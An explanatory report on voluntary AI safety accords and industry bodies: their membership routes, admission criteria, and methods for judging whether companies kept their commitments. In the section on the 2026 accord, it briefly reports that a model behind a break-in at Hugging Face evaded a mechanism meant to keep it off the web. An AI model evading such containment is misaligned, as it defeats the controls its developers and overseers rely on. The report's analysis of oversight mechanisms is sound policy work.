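# Membership and Suspension Rules in Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

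## What are voluntary AI safety accords, and how have companies joined them?

A voluntary AI safety accord is a published set of safety commitments that two or more AI companies have accepted without being legally required to. Governments arranged the best-known ones. In July 2023, seven American companies made commitments at President Joe Biden's White House. In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Donald Trump. Most of the commitments concern frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time. They include testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and letting outsiders check the developer's safety work.

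Nothing guarantees that a company will keep a promise of this kind. One idea for making the accords more credible is to let the group suspend or expel a company that breaks its word, as professional bodies and trade associations can, but most AI accords have no group with the power to do so.

### Signing and belonging

A signatory is a company that has signed an accord, while a member is a company admitted by a standing organisation that could, at least in principle, refuse or remove it. The public sees a list of company names in either case, but only a member can be removed by someone else.

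A group can remove a member only if someone can carry out the removal and the member has something to lose. A golf club can suspend a member who ignores its rules because it has a committee to make the decision and a course it can stop the member from using. The signatories of an open letter have only a list of names. If one of them later acts against the letter, the others can complain, but there is no committee to hear the complaint and the offender loses access to nothing. The letter's host might delete the name, but that would be an editorial decision, made without any rule the signatories had agreed on.

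Rules for removing members are normally found in organisations, and they provide for either suspension or expulsion. A suspended company temporarily loses its membership, or some of its benefits, and can return once it fixes the fault. An expelled company has no set date for returning and no right to return. A company that resigns chooses to leave. The title of BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes a related distinction. A company that agrees to have its models reviewed does not, by doing so, join a system of industry self-regulation.

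In the summer of 2023, AI companies signed a pledge and announced a membership organisation within weeks of each other. The first seven companies to make commitments at the White House promised, among other things, to join or set up forums for developing shared safety standards, according to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*. Four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) then announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, best practices and information-sharing, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Those four were now founding members of an organisation as well as signatories of a pledge, while Amazon, Inflection and Meta had only signed the pledge at that point.

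The list of signatories had grown to 16 companies by the time Trump won the 2024 election. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all of them whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said yes. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. It is hard to say how any of these answers affected a company's standing, because there was no organisation in which a company could resign or renew its membership. The administration that had collected the signatures was about to leave office, and nobody else maintained the list.

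### Three routes of entry

Companies have usually joined the best-known accords by government invitation. The host government chooses whom to invite and announces the names. CMSWire reports that the first seven signatories of 2023 came to the White House at Biden's invitation. Eight more companies followed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. FedScoop describes the commitments as having no explicit rules, which fits how the list grew in batches.

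The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says that the UK and South Korea, co-hosts of the Seoul summit, "secured commitment" from 16 companies. These include the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu.ai in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The press release calls them the most significant AI technology companies in the world but does not explain how the list was drawn up. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

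The Seoul text is more detailed than most. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight numbered commitments under three headings. Each company undertakes to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. The text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It has no clause on who may join later or on removing a signatory. The nearest provision covers changes to the promises rather than to membership, and allows a signatory to alter its approach as the science develops, provided that it does so openly and gives its reasons.

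Invitations can also be much narrower. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. An unpublished framework is not an accord as defined here, but the case shows how much a host can control entry by choosing whom to tell.

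Under open signature, someone publishes a text that any eligible company may sign on its own initiative. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is open in this way to providers of general-purpose AI models, who can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An open text also makes refusals visible. Meta announced that it would not sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Outsiders could read both as choices because both companies could have signed the whole code.

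China's main set of commitments seems to fall between these two routes. The country's AI Industry Alliance, an existing government-backed association of companies and research institutes, launched them in December 2024 and gathered signatures from 17 companies.

The remaining way to join is to apply to a body that decides whether to admit the company. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which requires applicants to meet its own criteria. Amazon and Meta joined this way in 2024. Of the arrangements so far, this one makes the later removal of a company easiest to imagine, because a body that can refuse applicants already has some way of judging companies.

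| Accord or body | Date | Route of entry | Companies | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Government invitation | 7, then 8 more, then Apple (16) | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Application to the Forum | 4 founders; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | None in the founding announcement |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Government invitation | 16, later 20 | None in the text |
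| Chinese AI Industry Alliance commitments | December 2024 | Signature through an industry alliance | 17 at launch | None known |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Open signature | About two dozen by August 2025 | None known |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Government invitation | 6 | None in the published quotations |

The last column contains little information. That is expected for the pledges, since nobody runs them. The Forum, however, is a standing organisation, and such organisations ordinarily have internal rules on ending a membership, whether or not they publish them.

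### The White House Accord of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the newest accord, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, with a second page for signatures. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, not a more powerful class of machine. Trump signed an order on the same day directing federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

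Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote the accord at length. The signatories first declare that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, starting with robust internal processes at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. They then set out four "layers of controls and audits."

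1. The company runs internal controls that monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls also have to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and sees to it that the company fixes any problem.
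3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they were committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them.

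The accord is probably best read as a standard for the whole industry that the six signatories promised to meet themselves. Mascellino and The National Law Review both say companies "should" establish the four layers, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, treats the layers as recommendations. Republic World writes that the document "mandates" them, which is much stronger than anything in the passages it quotes. Saying what every frontier developer "should" do describes good practice without committing any particular company. But the accord's closing sentence is in the first person ("each of our companies are committed to doing this"), and it would be odd to read that as mere advice.

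The accord leaves most of the detail open. The National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, and has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, or on publishing the results. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the text does not specify who will choose the auditors. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

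Signing may not have required much of the companies at first. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised to. Deutscher makes the same point about the internal controls but cautions that such controls do not always work. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to a series of such disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These three companies, half of the signatories, had recently reported the kind of failure that the first layer is supposed to prevent.

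### Who signed, and who was in the room

Six executives signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. All of them lead their companies except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. The newspaper gives no reasons and does not report whether anyone asked them to sign. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and Palantir had signed the White House commitments. A weakness of entry by invitation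 is that outsiders cannot tell from the list of six whether a company refused to sign or was never asked, whereas Meta's refusal of the European code was public.

### The dates set in December

The accord as quoted in September had no deadlines. Some were set on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the meeting, identifies the government side as the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

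According to a White House statement reported by Reuters (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies were to announce how they would put technical controls in place to monitor the alignment of their models. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes this passage more fully. The companies were to provide "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls by that date, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as critical areas, but could introduce the controls themselves later.

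The signatories committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review the company's compliance with the accord.

The order of these steps is a little awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check against. The companies "agreed" to the teams and auditors and "committed" to the standards, but they only "aim" to hold the board review, the one step that would compare a company's conduct with its promise. The company's own directors would make that comparison. Still, having dates is a considerable advance on September, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, provided that the company makes the appointment public.

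### Could a seventh company join, or one of the six leave?

The passages that Republic World and The Western Journal quote contain no clause on later signatures, admission, withdrawal or removal. They run from the opening declaration through the four layers and the regular meetings to the closing commitment. The White House's December statement, as Reuters and Sputnik report it, adds no such clause.

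A seventh company would therefore have to improvise. It could ask the White House to add its name, which might work, since the list of companies in the 2023 commitments more than doubled after the first signing. Or it could announce that it was adopting the four layers without signing anything. The accord's opening refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, so a company could fully meet the standard without being a signatory. But it would lack a place at the regular meetings where the signatories intend to work out standards and best practices. These meetings are the only thing in the quoted text that signatories have and outsiders do not, and it remains unclear who calls them, who may attend and whether the companies vote on decisions there.

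A body with power over entry might still develop. AP reports that on the day of the signing Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and of appointing someone to oversee the agreement. Hindustan Times notes that he did not specify how the committee would work. Amodei said on the same occasion that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". The Super Intelligence Force has since brought the signatories together and obtained dates from them, which is more than any official did for the 2023 companies after the change of administration. But its announced task, according to iDNES.cz, is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology, which is different from judging whether a company should remain a signatory.

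Leaving looks simpler, because no one has laid down a procedure for it. A signatory could announce its departure, or just stop doing what it promised and let others notice. The list has already changed once without any rule governing the change. Musk signed for xAI, which AP describes as now part of SpaceX, and in December the White House listed SpaceX among the companies taking part. It is unclear from the quoted text whether the promise now covers all of SpaceX or only the part that builds AI models.

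## How is a company judged fit to join without a measurable threshold?

The Frontier Model Forum publishes its conditions for admission, and none of them is a measurable threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing power or revenue. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must instead show that it can build or deploy frontier models, that it has a track record of safety and that it intends to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) repeats these criteria in shorter form, so they were still in use at the end of 2025.

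The Forum then had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, which joined on 20 May 2024. The news list on the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs into 2026, shows no later admission. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from late 2026, quotes executives from every member except Meta praising a new method for rating attacks on model safeguards. The missing quotation is only weak evidence that Meta has left, and the Forum did not announce a departure.

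This membership overlaps only partly with the White House Accord of September 2026. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the Forum's list, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign. It isn't known whether xAI or Nvidia applied to the Forum.

### Proven capability

Under the first criterion, a company must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. The Forum does not specify what evidence is required. Test results for an existing model would presumably be enough, but a company might also point to its researchers, chips or budget. Because the ability to deploy models at scale is enough, a cloud company could perhaps qualify by selling other developers' models to many customers.

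The Frontier Model Forum's membership wording was stricter at its launch. Google's announcement of July 2023, *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined ten months later, the Forum said members had to show they were "building toward or deploying" such models. The later wording could cover a company that has spent years building toward a frontier model without having one.

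For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In effect, an applicant may be up to a year behind the leader. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, and the definition does not specify which tests count or how many a model must lead on. A model that is excellent at coding but weak in biology could pass or fail depending on which tests are used.

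Meta's case shows how much people can differ over the word "frontier". In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's new Muse Wonder models bring "us to the frontier", according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026). AFP also described Meta's earlier Llama models as having lagged behind the rest of the industry. Yet Meta had by then belonged to the Forum, an organisation of frontier developers, for more than two years. This doesn't prove that the Forum made a mistake, since its definition leaves room for companies somewhat behind the leader and Zuckerberg was advertising a product. But an outsider could not have predicted from the word "frontier" alone that Meta would qualify in 2024.

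### A track record of safety

The second criterion has three parts.

- **Documentation.** The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- **Safety reviews.** It must provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that an assessment can lead it to delay or suspend a deployment.
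- **Research.** It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

Anyone can check the first part, because the acknowledgement and the guidelines have to be public. But the Forum sets no minimum quality for the guidelines, so a two-page statement of principles might count as much as a detailed plan with tests and limits. For the other two parts, the company gives its evidence to the Forum, which doesn't have to publish it. A review process that "may" delay a model satisfies the wording even if it has never delayed one, and the Forum would have to decide whether that matters. It would also have to decide how much research support is enough, since one university grant could be a serious contribution from a small developer but not from a company the size of Amazon.

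"Track record" is a slightly odd name for these criteria, since they concern documents, procedures and research rather than what has happened with the company's models. A developer whose models had caused several serious accidents could satisfy all three parts if its paperwork was in order, while a careful developer that had never published its guidelines would fail the first. The Forum's board may well ask about accidents in practice, but the published text does not require it to and sets no limit on how many accidents are acceptable.

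There is a case for judging a company by its procedures. Serious failures are rare and companies do not always disclose them, so a clean history may show only that a company is young or secretive. A new developer can put procedures in place before it releases its first model, although writing them down is fairly easy.

### Willingness to contribute, and who decides

The third and most concrete criterion requires a member to commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to supporting its safety work financially for at least three years. If the same condition applied to Amazon and Meta when they joined, their minimum terms run until May 2027. The Forum can easily check whether a member has paid, but participation is harder to judge because a company could send someone to every workshop and share nothing useful. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model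 Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* listed willingness to share research and information among the original conditions. The current criteria do not name it, although the members signed a separate agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The Forum is a non-profit in the American tax category for business associations, and its members' fees fund it. An operating board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. In December 2025 the board had six people, one from each company, most of them policy or public-affairs executives. The board probably makes the final decision on admissions, which would mean that employees of an applicant's competitors judge its case, but the published criteria do not explain who votes, what majority an applicant needs or whether it can appeal.

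Campus Technology reported in 2023 that the founders of the Frontier Model Forum planned to have an advisory board as well as an executive board and a working group. The Forum's current mission page mentions only an operating board. An advisory board with outside members could give a second opinion on whether an applicant was fit to join.

### What "frontier" means when the frontier moves

AI accords usually define a frontier model by comparing it with other models, so the definition's scope changes whenever someone releases a better one. The Forum's original 2023 definition was an extreme case, covering models whose capabilities exceed those of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, it stops applying to a model on release, because the model is then one of the existing models and cannot exceed itself. The four founders also could not all have been ahead of one another. They must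 have meant something looser, and the Forum has since adopted the 12-month definition, which it describes as intentionally broader than the state of the art so that more companies can contribute.

In 2023 the White House used two definitions of the models its voluntary commitments covered. The definitions affected how much a signatory had taken on, but not who could sign. In the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the companies that signed in September, compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced.

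Suppose a single score measured how powerful a model is. The industry's best model scores 100, a company's own best scores 90, and the company's next model will score 95. The September wording covers the new model because 95 is more than 90, but the July wording does not because 95 is less than 100. The table adds the Seoul definition, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Forum's current definition, assuming the best model in wide use for at least a year scores 80.

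| New model's score | July 2023 wording: above 100 | September 2023 wording: above 90 | Seoul wording: 100 or more | Forum's current wording: above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 95 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 105 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The September wording made sense for the companies that signed it. Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to build the most powerful model in the world, so under the July wording they could have signed without ever owing a safety report on a model. But comparing a new model only with its developer's own earlier models also has strange results. A model that scores 25 is within scope if its developer's previous best scored 20, while a cheaper model from the industry leader that scores 98 is outside scope if the leader's previous best scored 100, even though the cheaper model is far more capable than the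 one that scored 25 and probably more dangerous.

Release dates can matter as much as capability. Two rivals might be about to release models that score 105 and 104. Under the July wording, both models are within scope if the weaker one comes out first. If the stronger one comes out a day earlier, the weaker one is out of scope because the frontier has moved to 105.

The meaning of "current" is also unclear. The July text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. If the frontier was fixed at signing, nearly every major new model would soon have been within scope, but if it moved with the industry, the commitments would cover only models more capable than any existing one. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not cover systems at or below the level of GPT-4 or, apparently, narrower systems. A specialised biology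 model might be weak overall and still help someone make a weapon.

Real models do not have a single score. One may lead in mathematics and trail in computer security, and none of these texts names a test or anyone to judge the comparison. The company therefore decides for itself whether its new model is more powerful "overall", at least until someone challenges it.

### Fixed numbers in law

Legislators have been more willing to set numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than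 $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

A developer can estimate in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, and the estimate requires no judgment about the company. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

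Computing power measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. A developer with better methods or data can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a specialised model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous while far below either threshold. A model can also gain capability after training if its developer lets it work longer on each question. Conversely, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train on poor data and end up with a mediocre model that poses no threat.

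Revenue is even less closely tied to what a model can do. A laboratory funded by investors might train the most capable model in the world before it sells anything. If $500 million in revenue were the only entry criterion, many supermarket chains would qualify. California avoids this by applying the revenue test only to companies that have passed the compute test. But because both tests must be met, a dangerous developer escapes the heaviest duties if it falls below either threshold.

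### Rules, standards and the cost of discretion

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislator has already decided what speed is too fast and a court only has to establish how fast the driver was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because the court must also decide, after the event, what was excessive. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what is allowed.

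The comparison depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose that drafting a good numerical criterion for the Forum would take 100 more days of expert work than drafting a vague one, and that the vague one adds ten days to every application. The numerical criterion would make up for the extra drafting time after ten applications. The Forum's news list shows two admissions since its founding, so on these invented figures the Forum was right not to draft one. Kaplow also observed that precedents can turn a standard into something more like a rule. For that to happen, the Forum would have to publish its reasons, but its announcement about Amazon and Meta did little more than restate the criteria.

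The Forum's members have a stake in who gets admitted. They might prefer to shut out a rival, especially if membership impresses customers or governments, and a phrase like "track record of safety" would give them a respectable reason for almost any refusal. Competition law limits what they may do, but a rejected company would first have to show that the stated reason was false, which would be much easier with a measurable threshold.

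They might also be too generous. The Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year. If all of that came from fees and the six members paid equal shares, each paid $500,000, a trivial sum for them but a sixth of the Forum's revenue. Another paying member would add to that revenue and let the Forum claim to represent more of the industry. But the Forum has only six members after three years, which suggests that it does not admit every company willing to pay. It may be shutting rivals out, or few companies may have applied. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the Forum does not report whom it has refused.

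Defenders of discretion can reply that fixed thresholds become outdated. In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. The threshold once covered only a handful of leaders but now includes many ordinary competitors, so a body that used it to set membership would have grown without anyone deciding to expand it. A developer that wants to avoid legal duties can also stop training just below the threshold.

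I think the first half of this reply is stronger than the second, at least for a membership body.

Companies have a reason to stay below a law's threshold because the law imposes burdens, but applicants to a membership body would have a reason to exceed its threshold because they want what it offers. They might, for example, use more computing power on a model than it needed. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would not have to manipulate the number, because it could choose not to apply.

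The European law's 10^25 figure creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also change the figure or designate a model trained with less compute as high-impact. A membership body could adopt a similar compromise by admitting any company above a published line unless the body gave written reasons for refusing, and by letting companies below the line argue their case. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a planned body that faces the same choice, as its scope is undecided. A membership body would still need judgement to assess an applicant's safety record, because nobody has yet proposed a convincing number for that. It would help if at least some of the people judging did not work for the applicant's competitors.

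## How is it decided that a company has broken its commitment?

Suppose an AI company promises to test its new models for biological weapons risks before releasing them. It releases a model in May and publishes test results in June. Before anyone can call this a breach, they have to establish whether the company promised only to run the tests before release or also to publish the results by then. They also have to establish when the tests took place, since the company may have run them in April. Someone has to be responsible for deciding, and that person needs to know how sure to be before announcing a breach.

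People arguing about AI companies often confuse breaking a promise with making a vague one or keeping quiet about it. The AI accords do not name anyone to decide which has happened, so outside researchers and campaigners have tried to do so.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of compliance. It scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on evidence available by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who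 need it.

Two researchers separately judged each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly so that companies could control their scores through what they chose to publish.

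The average score was 53.3%, or about 256 of the 480 points. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13.3%.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

The companies that signed in July 2023 had only two months' head start on those that signed in September, and both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. The scores support this. Six of the seven July companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Being a large frontier developer seems to matter more to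 a company's score than having signed early.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, either because the company did nothing or because it acted without publishing anything. The average therefore does not show that companies broke 46.7% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish. Security teams also have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, so low scores on the commitment to protect them are weak evidence of poor security.

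A few judgements can also noticeably change a commitment's average score. The paper gives the average for the weights commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets none of the three points in the text but all three in the detailed scores.

Some of the points were generous. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images, although they do not make models that produce either. Those marks account for up to 32 of the 256 points, and leaving them out would lower the average to 50%. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory. That approach is reasonable for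 measuring effort, but it is poorly suited to finding breaches because it overlooks the contradictory conduct that would reveal them.

A company could also lose points over a model that its promise didn't cover. The July 2023 commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry frontier, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model.

Even with a detailed rubric, the two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Two people deciding each point by coin flip would agree on about 50%. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "advance privacy", and to differences in how much detail companies publish. Companies can also dispute the results. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws) towards its commitments, but the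 researchers withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

### Asking the companies

Researchers can also ask the companies what they have done. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, which eventually had 27 signatories. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed how well the signatories had kept the accord's eight commitments, using only the companies' own accounts.

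The Center, a policy institute at New York University, drew on three occasions when companies could report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates in September, and the Center wrote to all 27 companies in December. Warner received some information from 85% of the companies, but only 12 replied to the Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

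In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partially met, or "not met or no information provided", and took each company's best rating from the three occasions as its overall result. It judged companies more strictly where the accord used binding language than where the accord only gave examples of what they might do.

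A company can receive the lowest rating because it did nothing to meet a commitment or because it didn't report what it did. Companies that sent no report account for 65.5% of the lowest ratings. Anthropic's letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education, so Anthropic received the lowest rating on that one. It may have done nothing to educate the public, or the person writing the letter may have forgotten to mention it.

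The Brennan Center (2025) also accepted companies' claims without checking them. Twelve days after the deadline, Amazon (2025) emailed a general statement about responsible AI that described extensive testing of its Nova models for various threats but did not mention elections. Based on that email, the Center rated Amazon as having met the commitment to assess its models for election-related risks.

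Asking a company can bring out work it never published, but an unanswered email proves very little. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability under which others must be able to observe a company's conduct, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and to impose consequences. The Center could request a justification but not require one. Even Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not get an answer from everyone.

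### A promise anyone can check

The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it depends on whether a company had a framework on its website by the deadline. The framework had to focus on severe risks and appear by the next AI summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories at about the time of the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The best estimate is therefore that 11 met the deadline. Seven had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

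IBM and Samsung were borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, while Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. A judge who accepted both would count 13 companies, but a stricter one might reject both, along with xAI's document, which was labelled a draft, and count ten.

Four of the 20 had also signed very late. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, three days before the deadline, that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. Magic had a framework, but it would be harsh to treat the other three like companies that had almost nine months to prepare one, even though they chose to sign that late. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published frameworks, counting xAI's draft.

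By March, Nvidia had brought the number of signatories with a framework to 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The total was still 12 in November, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies. A month later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed the other 12, including Nvidia, as having fulfilled their commitment, which treats publishing a little late as good enough. A body judging breaches could reasonably do the same, but it would need to decide how late is too late.

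The duty is easy to check because it requires so little. A company could meet it by publishing a weak framework, or by publishing a good one and then ignoring it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, therefore rated what the frameworks contained. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, but a good rating for a framework does not show that the company follows it.

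### A promise outsiders cannot check

Under the strongest Seoul commitment, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below thresholds the company has set. This commitment is also the hardest to verify. To show that a company broke it, an outsider would need to know where the company had set the threshold, how dangerous the model was with its safeguards in place, and whether the company developed or deployed it anyway. The public can usually see only the threshold and the release of the finished model.

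The wording makes it even harder to show that a company has broken its commitment. According to the text archived by AGORA, companies must have processes for continuing only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can complete more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. In the company's own test, the model completes 18%, so the company releases it. An outside tester then gives the model better instructions, and it completes 27%. The company has misjudged the risk, but it has arguably kept its promise, because it acted on its own assessment. A stronger criticism would be that the assessment was careless, since the companies also promised to assess risks properly.

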